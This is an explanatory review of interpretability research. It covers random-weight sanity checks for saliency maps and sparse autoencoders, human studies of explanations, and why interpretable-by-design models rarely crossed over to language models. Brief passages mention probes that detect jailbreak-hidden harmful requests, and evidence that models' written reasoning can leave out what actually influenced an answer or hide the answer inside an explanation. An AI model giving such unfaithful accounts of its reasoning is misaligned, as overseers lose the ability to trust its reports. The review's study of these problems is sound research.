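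The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits. The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Someone who already knows that a picture shows a bird can easily accept such an outline as an explanation of the network's answer.

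Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which causes a subtler problem. Take four pixels from an invented picture of a digit, where 0 is background:

| Pixel value | Gradient, trained network | Product | Gradient, random network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both products are zero on the background, so both maps show the shape of the digit. The maps have opposite signs, but a viewer who looks only at each pixel's intensity would miss that. With real images, the signed correlation between the original maps and the new ones fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird's outline remained visible after several more layers were randomized.

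*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the test depends on the images used. In some of its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still respond, in other settings, to what a network has learned. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the pixels.

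### The same test for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues explicitly borrowed this test for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They copied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the weights with random ones that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the originals and the copies. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged whether marked tokens fit a description, a test called fuzzing.

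In a paper at ICLR 2026, the features of random models in many cases scored about as well as those of trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

A control experiment suggests why. The researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, and the scores dropped to near chance. A randomised transformer still starts from the same vector for every "Tuesday", and its random layers don't erase that regularity. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and a language model could describe it accurately, even though the transformer had learned nothing about days.

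The trained and random models did differ in another respect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low. The autoencoders had therefore picked up some of what the trained models learned, but the average description score did not reflect it.

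Earlier comparisons had been more favourable. Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and work on chess models found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because rare words already tend to correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the system that wrote and scored the descriptions.

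### Known features and partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so an autoencoder can't be checked against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from features they had chosen. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

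The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, which is 1 when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always outputting the average. When features differed in frequency, as they probably do in language, all four autoencoder designs reached about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so an autoencoder could leave out the rarest ones and still reconstruct the activations almost as well.

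Differences in feature frequency don't fully explain the failure. When every feature was equally common, three designs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched 3 of the 3,200. Evidently, many sets of directions can rebuild the same activations fairly well. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this easier setting, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active features. Their artificial data are based on the assumptions that superposition is real and that features occur independently, so the recovery rates may not carry over to a language model.

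For real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one component was random. Some had fixed random directions for rebuilding the activations, and others had a fixed random encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. A looser version allowed the directions to move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The paper summarises the results as follows:

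| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are very close, but the looser version is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move these features a long way towards something meaningful.

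The differences were larger when the directions were completely fixed. The autoencoder explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, while a fully trained one scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing. But concept detection hardly suffered, and in one comparison both versions scored 0.70. Some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

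### Random baselines for other methods

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem well beyond autoencoders. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. In a similar demonstration with language, a classifier trained on the activations of a BERT with completely random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The random network hadn't learned sentiment, but its activations still carried information about the words.

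The paper recommends comparing every finding with the result from a suitable random alternative. Researchers can randomise a whole network or a single block, rotate activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. The rotation experiment in network dissection was an early test of this kind. Comparing probe results with those from a random network eliminated some apparent findings and made others much smaller. Beating a random baseline is still weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network can all do so.

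An explanation can pass a test that changes a network's activations and still be wrong. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a way to translate its variables into activations. They then change the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found near-perfect translations for randomly initialised Pythia models on a standard language task. A sufficiently complicated translation can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but it also rules out concepts that a network stores in a nonlinear form.

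### Do sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks?

If autoencoder features capture a model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should do well when examples are scarce or misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at ICML in 2025, tested this under four conditions: little training data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built from the features did better on some datasets, but under every condition they did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations.

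The researchers also tested whether autoencoders could be useful some of the time, by comparing a combination of autoencoder and ordinary probes with a combination of ordinary probes alone. Including the autoencoder probes did not consistently improve results. Autoencoders had looked promising for finding misleading patterns and mistakes in datasets, but simpler methods could find them too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels called the results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted earlier, and added that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

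Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view after studying one safety task in detail. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on probes for detecting harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. Some test prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to put a harmful prompt into capital letters. The training prompts used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

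Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, and retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the relevant information.

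The team decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They also relied on other negative results, including AxBench's on steering. Smith and colleagues did not call autoencoders useless. They had learned from the features that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, and they corrected this before comparing the methods. The failure also does not prove that autoencoders missed a concept the model has, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. If it doesn't, the linear probe could be combining many other concepts.

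They also criticised averaging description scores over features chosen at random. Suppose nine features are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.86, but weighting each score by how often its feature is active gives 0.56. The second figure better represents what a person would see when looking up the features active on a typical token.

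### Three levels of evaluation

None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had set out three levels of evidence on this question. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. A suitable baseline is how much human-written explanations help. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a measurable proxy instead of people, such as the number of inputs in a rule.

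Tests that use a stand-in for experiments with people matter most for later work. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these tests most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the kind of model or measure helps. They also accepted them when a method was immature or when experiments with people would be unethical. Been Kim later led the work on TCAV and co-wrote the 2018 paper on heat maps, and Finale Doshi-Velez co-wrote the 2022 study of leakage in concept bottlenecks.

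OpenAI's test of neuron descriptions closely resembles the exercise in which people predict a model's output, except that GPT-4 makes the predictions. By the 2017 definition, this test, detection and fuzzing are all substitutes for tests with people, and their value depends on how well their results match human judgments.

### Readable models and apartment prices

Interpretable-by-design research often assumed that people would benefit from seeing how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. For the apartments in the main comparisons, the two models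 gave the same rounded prices, so only the presentation differed.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, so this model was the most simulatable in Lipton's terms. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since the model's predictions were more accurate than people's own estimates.

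The model made a large mistake on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and a repeat with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result. Information overload seems to have been the reason, since the difference almost disappeared when people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the weights also corrected errors better when they had made their own estimates before seeing the model.

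These results count against a simple version of Rudin's case, in which a readable model automatically lets people catch its errors. The participants were members of the public estimating a dozen prices, so the results don't show that transparency is useless to an expert with days to audit a model.

### Trusting wrong answers about birds

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) was the first large test of the period's image models with people. Researchers at Princeton recruited 950 participants for 19 small studies. They compared GradCAM, a post-hoc method, with three designs meant to be interpretable: ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image.

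In one task, people saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people had to use the explanations. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice from four (chance is 25%) |
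|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did somewhat better than GradCAM, because people believed wrong predictions about 20 points less often than correct ones with ProtoPNet, and only 5 points less often with GradCAM. But GradCAM was better for choosing among four species, at least when the network was right. When the network was wrong, people using GradCAM chose correctly 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. So the models designed for interpretability had no consistent advantage over the post-hoc method.

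Common automatic measures of heat-map quality had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the predictions, so improving those measures might not have helped users. People still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one.

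The study had to simplify the models considerably. A full ProtoTree explanation has up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in early trials, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for hiding the prototypes' scores and grouping prototypes by class, which isn't how such models reach a decision. It also argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. These are good reasons not to treat the table as a ranking of the methods, but they don't account for the finding that people believed wrong predictions, which they also did with both kinds of heat map.

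### Do people correct a concept bottleneck?

In 2020, Koh and colleagues only simulated the expert who corrects a bottleneck model's concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested how 705 real people behaved. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The model had six yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and classified eight of each person's ten items correctly.

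| Help from the model | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts improved their accuracy compared with giving them no help. Compared with showing only the model's answer, the overall gains were small and not statistically significant. On emails that the model got wrong, however, seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy from 55% to 68%.

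About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When the model had a sparrow's concept wrong, people changed it 33% of the time, compared with 5% when the concept was right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People therefore made corrections mostly in the right places, but unlike the simulated expert of 2020, they left most errors uncorrected. Excluding people who never changed a concept raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. Those who used the feature may simply have been more careful, though Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

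The researchers conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people are willing to interact with them. The sparrow test was favourable in one respect, because the researchers avoided the problem of species-wide labels by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checking the labels by hand.

### How often do researchers ask people?

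In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of papers and found that 128 of the 18,254 on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation with people. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such testing. They found that the studies were often weak. Thirteen didn't report the number of participants, and some just asked people whether a method was explainable. Some papers without a human study argued that a model explainable by design didn't need one, which is the assumption Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against.

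Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, who include Rudin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of the apartment study, reported a higher figure in *Position* (2026). They used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The most common topic, at 31%, was explanation by concepts, including sparse autoencoders. When the researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers, they agreed with 88% of them.

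Neither count separates language models from other systems. The 11% figure is the better guide to current practice, but it includes many papers about images. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language, had already found that researchers rarely tested explanations in real applications. Studies with people exist but tend to be small, like Paulo and colleagues' check of 81 feature descriptions. Network dissection had already used people in a similar way, to check names rather than test whether they were useful.

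Researchers usually leave people out of these tests because of the cost. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes human judgement as the supposed gold standard but considers it impractical for research that produces explanations automatically. The Princeton researchers disputed that human studies are too expensive in general, noting that a study of GradCAM with 50 people had cost 70 dollars. Recruiting the public is cheap, but designing a good study takes time, and a crowd worker may have no use for an explanation of one attention head. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation can make sense to interpretability researchers and not to experts in other fields, or the reverse. They propose asking people to predict a model's behaviour or find the cause of an error, with and without the explanation.

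Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that mainly aims to understand how networks work from most of their criticism. The exemption covers much of the work on language models, where the person using the explanation is often the researcher who produced it. But claims that such explanations will help people oversee models still need evidence from the people who would do the overseeing.

Automated judges can score millions of features, which people can't, and are useful for comparing descriptions of the same model. But their agreement with people is limited. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 crowd workers made 400 judgements of how well a model's responses met written objectives. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.497 with a language model's scores, so each set of scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

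Practical tasks don't need a judge when the right answer is known, as it is in detecting harmful requests. They can show that a method is worth using, or that one that needs less compute does just as well, but not that an explanation is correct. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly without explaining the model's concept of harm.

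## Why did so little of the programme cross over directly?

Interpretability research grew quickly while its main subject was changing from image classifiers to language models, so a general loss of interest can't explain why few of the older designs carried over. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. They found only 23 from 2024 when they searched for "machine learning" together with "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned.

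The second figure is far too low, because the database leaves out the blogs and forums where much of this research appeared, and many relevant papers don't use the term. The first covers all kinds of readable models, including those for tabular data. Calderon and Reichart counted only work on language, using a language model to pick out about 2,000 relevant papers from over 14,000. They found that output had doubled since large language models arrived. None of these counts measures how often language researchers used or cited bottlenecks, prototypes or self-explaining networks, so explanations for the break rest mainly on the obstacles that later projects met and on researchers' own accounts.

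### Missing labels and expensive training

Text generation has no fixed set of answers, and no short list of concepts covers it. Most text versions of the older designs, including B-cos LM and the early prototype models for text, avoided this problem by remaining classifiers. When CB-LLM generated text, it had at most 14 named concepts. Guide Labs had to build a concept library before it could train Steerling-8B.

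The lack of labels was therefore a serious obstacle for concept bottlenecks, but it explains less about the other designs. Prototype models and self-explaining networks never needed named concepts, and the next token already serves as a label of sorts at every position in a training text. Yet PRISM, which brought the Duke prototypes to text generation, appeared only in 2026.

Cost may have held these designs back. Image researchers could cheaply adapt a network that someone else had trained, as the Duke group did when it added concept whitening with one more pass over the data. Training Steerling-8B would take a hundred Nvidia H100 chips about three weeks, assuming a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip and not counting failed attempts or the labelling of the training text. PRISM's largest model needed about 800 times less computing than Steerling-8B in its main runs,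 by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. CB-LLM added layers to a model that Meta had already trained. This is what one would expect if universities couldn't afford to train large models from scratch, but it doesn't show that anyone dropped plans for a larger readable model for lack of money.

Total cost also doesn't explain why the richest companies didn't build such models. Anthropic trained language models with more readable neurons in 2022, then turned to sparse autoencoders largely for technical reasons. OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, but these need far more computing than ordinary models of similar ability. Companies care about how much more a readable model costs than an ordinary one that does the same job.

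In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warned that developers might reject interpretable models that were less accurate, needed more computing or worked poorly with standard software. Their example was capsule networks, a design for image models with some built-in interpretability. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits but had not been competitive on anything much harder than the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

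Many people who want explanations don't train models. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that insurers and lenders usually lack the expertise to develop readable models. They buy or download a general-purpose model and think about interpretability later, so a method that requires retraining is of little use to them. Most other researchers also improve performance without regard to readability, so the designers of readable models are always catching up.

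Whether a method works on finished models explains the record better than training costs alone. Network dissection, interventions on units and tests with random weights all work on finished models, and they have close counterparts in language research. Bottlenecks and prototypes require changes to the model and have few close counterparts there. TCAV fits this pattern less well, because it also works on finished models, yet later work on steering mostly traces its ideas to other sources. Being easy to apply evidently helped a method's chances but did not ensure that language researchers would take it from the image literature.

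### Models that write their own reasons

People who want a reason from a chatbot can ask for one. Calderon and Reichart found that language researchers had studied much the same kinds of explanation for a decade, until large language models brought a marked shift towards explanations in ordinary language. In other fields that use language models, such as medicine and the social sciences, these explanations now appear in nearly half the papers on interpretability. A language model categorised the papers, and its choices matched those of human experts over 90% of the time.

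So written reasons did become popular at about the right time, but we can't tell from the figures whether people would otherwise have used a concept bottleneck. Researchers outside language processing also favoured SHAP and LIME, two post-hoc methods that score each input's influence on a prediction. Calderon and Reichart think this is probably because the software is easy to use. Researchers in those other fields were less interested than developers in a model's internal parts, so they were unlikely to build readable models.

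Language models' ability to write out reasons for their answers probably reduced users' demand for models that were interpretable by design more than it changed interpretability researchers' plans. Researchers kept studying neurons and activations after models became fluent. By 2023 they had evidence that a chain of thought could leave out what had influenced an answer, which gave them a reason to look for more reliable explanations.

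### From single decisions to unforeseen behaviour

Rudin wanted explanations for people affected by particular decisions, such as a defendant refused bail, whereas Räuker and colleagues wanted help discovering failures that nobody had thought to test for. In their example, no dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, though people can usually recognise one, so a method that relies on a fixed dataset will miss some. A concept bottleneck has the same weakness, since its explanations can't include a concept that nobody listed.

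Researchers worried about advanced AI took up this aim. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he wanted the field to study models much as biologists study organisms and find out whether there was cause for concern. A researcher with that goal has good reason to prefer a sparse autoencoder to a bottleneck, because the autoencoder doesn't require a list of concepts in advance.

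The older aim persisted, however. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that opacity keeps AI out of some uses altogether, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explanations. Explaining single decisions can also uncover unforeseen behaviour. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a hospital that wanted staff to enter patient data into a computer and accepted only applicants with programming experience. In another case, applicants for a clerk's job were rejected if they didn't mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. Nobody would have thought to include floor-buffing in a test for bias, but an explanation of one rejection might have revealed the requirement. These cases were found by investigators of hiring practices, though, so they illustrate what explanations could do but aren't evidence that existing methods can do it.

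The new aim doesn't clearly favour reverse engineering either. In the same interview, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called "really boring" but effective. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains why his team gave up more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models in favour of work it can check on practical tasks. The change of aim therefore explains why fixed concept lists lost appeal, but it explains little about prototypes, whose references come from training examples.

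### Did earlier failures put researchers off?

There is direct testimony that the reputation of one older method, heat maps of important pixels, mattered. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's communities, reports that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from these maps, and Olah has since confirmed this motive more than once. Researchers were becoming sceptical of the maps, partly because of experiments like those of Adebayo and colleagues with random weights.

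But heat maps are a post-hoc method, so their failures could have been an argument for building readable models instead. By 2021, researchers had found that concept bottlenecks leaked information and that prototype networks could match image parts that looked nothing alike. Language researchers might have avoided both designs for these reasons, though there is no comparable testimony that they did.

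Räuker and colleagues called the status quo of the entire field "largely unproductive" and complained that researchers tested methods on small networks, showed only their best examples and treated hypotheses as conclusions. Post-hoc research continued despite these criticisms. Sparse autoencoders attracted a great deal of work and later did badly in several tests against random baselines. Hendrycks and Hiscott reported in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind had decided to give mechanistic work a lower priority, but DeepMind's own statement concerned only basic research on sparse autoencoders. Researchers tolerated failures in post-hoc methods for years, so the failures of designed models can't be the main reason those models received less attention.

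### A proposal to replace both approaches

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* concludes more broadly from this history that neither post-hoc interpretation nor interpretability by design has been fruitful. Post-hoc researchers propose methods, others debunk them, and nobody can be sure when a method is faithful. Models designed to be interpretable usually constrain only one part of the network. For example, one older type of question-answering model breaks a question into steps such as "find", "filter" and "take the largest number". A reader can follow the steps, but a small black-box network carries out each one and may not do what the step's name suggests.

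Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe three alternatives, which all use ordinary architectures but change the training. In the first, researchers choose an explanation method and train the model so that this method describes it faithfully. But if a second network writes the explanations, it may learn to encode the answer in them. Rationale models had the same problem when a selector signalled the answer through its choice of words.

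The second alternative makes faithfulness easy to measure. Suppose an explanation ranks "dreadful" as the most important word in a film review. One can delete the word and see whether the prediction changes, but an ordinary model may behave oddly on any text with a gap, because few texts in its training had one. Training the model on many texts with words hidden at random prepares it for gaps and makes the test fairer. One can then search for the explanation that scores best on the test. Researchers have used this approach with standard language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2.

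The third is a model that explains itself in words. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider this the riskiest of the three because nobody knows how to make such explanations faithful. Models learn from people what explanations should look like, but people can't see how a model reached its answer, so training favours explanations that sound convincing.

Later work includes versions of all three ideas, but similarity alone doesn't show that the proposal inspired them. Liu and colleagues' 2025 defence against accidental codes addresses the main weakness of the first idea, and Steerling-8B's training on masked text resembles the second. The third has received the most attention because reasoning models now routinely write explanations, and the 2025 tests with planted hints support the warning about it. The old division is also still in use, for instance in Gao and colleagues' 2026 survey.

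### Three research communities

Explainable AI, language processing and mechanistic interpretability developed largely as separate communities. The boundaries are rough, and some people belong to more than one.

| Community | Main places of publication | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Machine learning and computer vision conferences | Heat maps, concept bottlenecks, prototypes |
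| Language processing | Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the BlackBoxNLP workshop | Probes, attention maps, studies of single neurons |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Blogs, forums and invitation-only workshops until mid-2023, then also machine learning conferences | Circuits, changes to activations, sparse autoencoders |

Language researchers were publishing detailed studies of what neural networks learn about grammar by 2016. They held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main ACL conference added an interpretability track in 2020. But machine learning researchers as a whole paid more attention to images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. The count covers all of machine learning, not just interpretability,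 so it shows only that a researcher who followed the general conferences would have seen much more work on vision than on language.

The mechanistic community also began with image networks, in a series of articles that Olah and others at OpenAI published from 2020 to 2021. Some of them then moved to Anthropic and switched to language models. Many newcomers had no background in language processing, or even in machine learning, and joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. A training programme called MATS became a common way to enter the field. Some members argued against publishing any findings, because better understanding might speed up dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic research.

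The newcomers' methods were often familiar to language researchers, who complained on social media that the work was "not new" or that people were reinventing probes. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which left out most of the earlier work. In an influential 2022 guide, Nanda counted activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper by Meng and colleagues, who had used it to trace facts, but classified that paper as not mechanistic. Two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

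Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the word "mechanistic" often describes a paper's authors better than its methods. They write from the language-processing side of the dispute, and much of their evidence is posts by their colleagues. These complaints mostly concern probes and similar tools, so they are only indirect evidence about why bottlenecks and prototypes had so little influence.

### The accusation of reinvention

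Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey *Toward Transparent AI*, made a broader accusation in 2023. He argued that AI safety researchers were ignoring older work, then repeating it under new names. Only one of the survey's 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on work from the safety community. This shows how much other work there was to read, though the counts also depend on how the survey divided the field.

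Casper's main example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had discussed the mixing of concepts across neurons, which they called "entanglement", since at least 2012, and had developed many methods for separating them. He also thought Anthropic had overstated the novelty of SoLU, its activation function that makes neurons compete, because the image network AlexNet had used a form of competition between neurons in 2012. Casper also wondered why safety researchers did so little work on training readable models, since such training combines well with post-hoc analysis. He guessed that a small community had followed its founders' interests and had no shared benchmarks that encouraged combining methods.

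*Toward Transparent AI* had already found that researchers rarely combined the two approaches, so the safety community was not unusual in this respect. Casper, a well-placed critic, also said he had often heard people in that community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading widely, but this is one person's account.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post by a mechanistic researcher, gives a technical reply to claims of this kind. It argues that methods for disentangling concepts nearly always assume fewer important concepts than dimensions, in which case one can hope to give each concept its own perpendicular axis. This fails under superposition, because a layer like the pentagon network's has more features than dimensions. The researcher admits to having taken only a shallow look at the older literature. If this description is right, though, the older methods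 addressed a related but easier problem, and Anthropic's work was more than a change of name.

A missing citation can wrongly suggest that researchers did not know about related work. One reader of Casper's criticism asked why the developers of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a network works, had not engaged with closely related research by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. One of the developers replied that they had known this research well and thought their own was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their post. Other readers remarked that separate groups often work on the same problem under different names, and that a new description can sometimes help.

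Accounts of the field still tend to leave out models designed to be readable. The historical section of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) mentions rule-based interpretable models in its heading, but the text goes from heat maps, LIME and SHAP to probes, attention and circuits. A student who relied on this history wouldn't learn that people had built concept bottlenecks or prototype networks.

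The separation between communities is therefore a good explanation for missing credit and repeated work, but a weaker one for why people didn't build readable language models. Language researchers had their own tradition of rationale models, and Anthropic's researchers had tried to train more readable neurons. Both groups knew the general idea of designing for interpretability and ran into technical problems with it.

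### People who worked in both periods

Several of the clearest links between the two periods are researchers who carried their own methods from one to the other. David Bau worked on network dissection, then on image generators, and in 2022 on editing facts in GPT models, using a formula from the work on images. Bau has since joined the mechanistic interpretability community, helped organise a series of workshops in New England, and co-written the 2025 review of the field's open problems.

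Tsui-Wei Weng's group provides a similar link for concept bottlenecks. Weng and Tuomas Oikarinen created CLIP-Dissect, which became part of the label-free bottleneck for images, and they also helped create CB-LLM. This university group took a design from images to language, largely by using existing models to supply what people had once provided by hand.

Been Kim's career shows that a person can cross over more easily than a method. Kim led the work on TCAV, which left few clear traces in later work on steering, and co-wrote the original concept bottleneck paper. In 2024 Kim and Pang Wei Koh, the bottleneck paper's first author, helped write a mathematical paper on the limits of post-hoc scores for input importance. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite Kim's argument that people should develop new concepts to understand machines, instead of explaining everything in terms they already know.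 That argument goes against the usual practice in concept bottlenecks, where people choose familiar concepts in advance.

Julius Adebayo and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail went furthest in trying to revive the original programme. Adebayo led the 2018 work on heat maps, and the two worked together on concept bottlenecks for image generation before founding Guide Labs. Adebayo (2024) connects these stages in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay updated in 2026. It blames the models for the poor results of heat maps and sparse autoencoders in tests against random baselines, arguing that ordinary training does nothing to organise a model's knowledge in a form that later explanations could rely on. The essay promotes the company's product, but it is first-hand evidence that the failures of post-hoc methods led at least one researcher back to interpretability by design. As a company, Guide Labs could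 train Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, 135 times as many as in PRISM's main runs.

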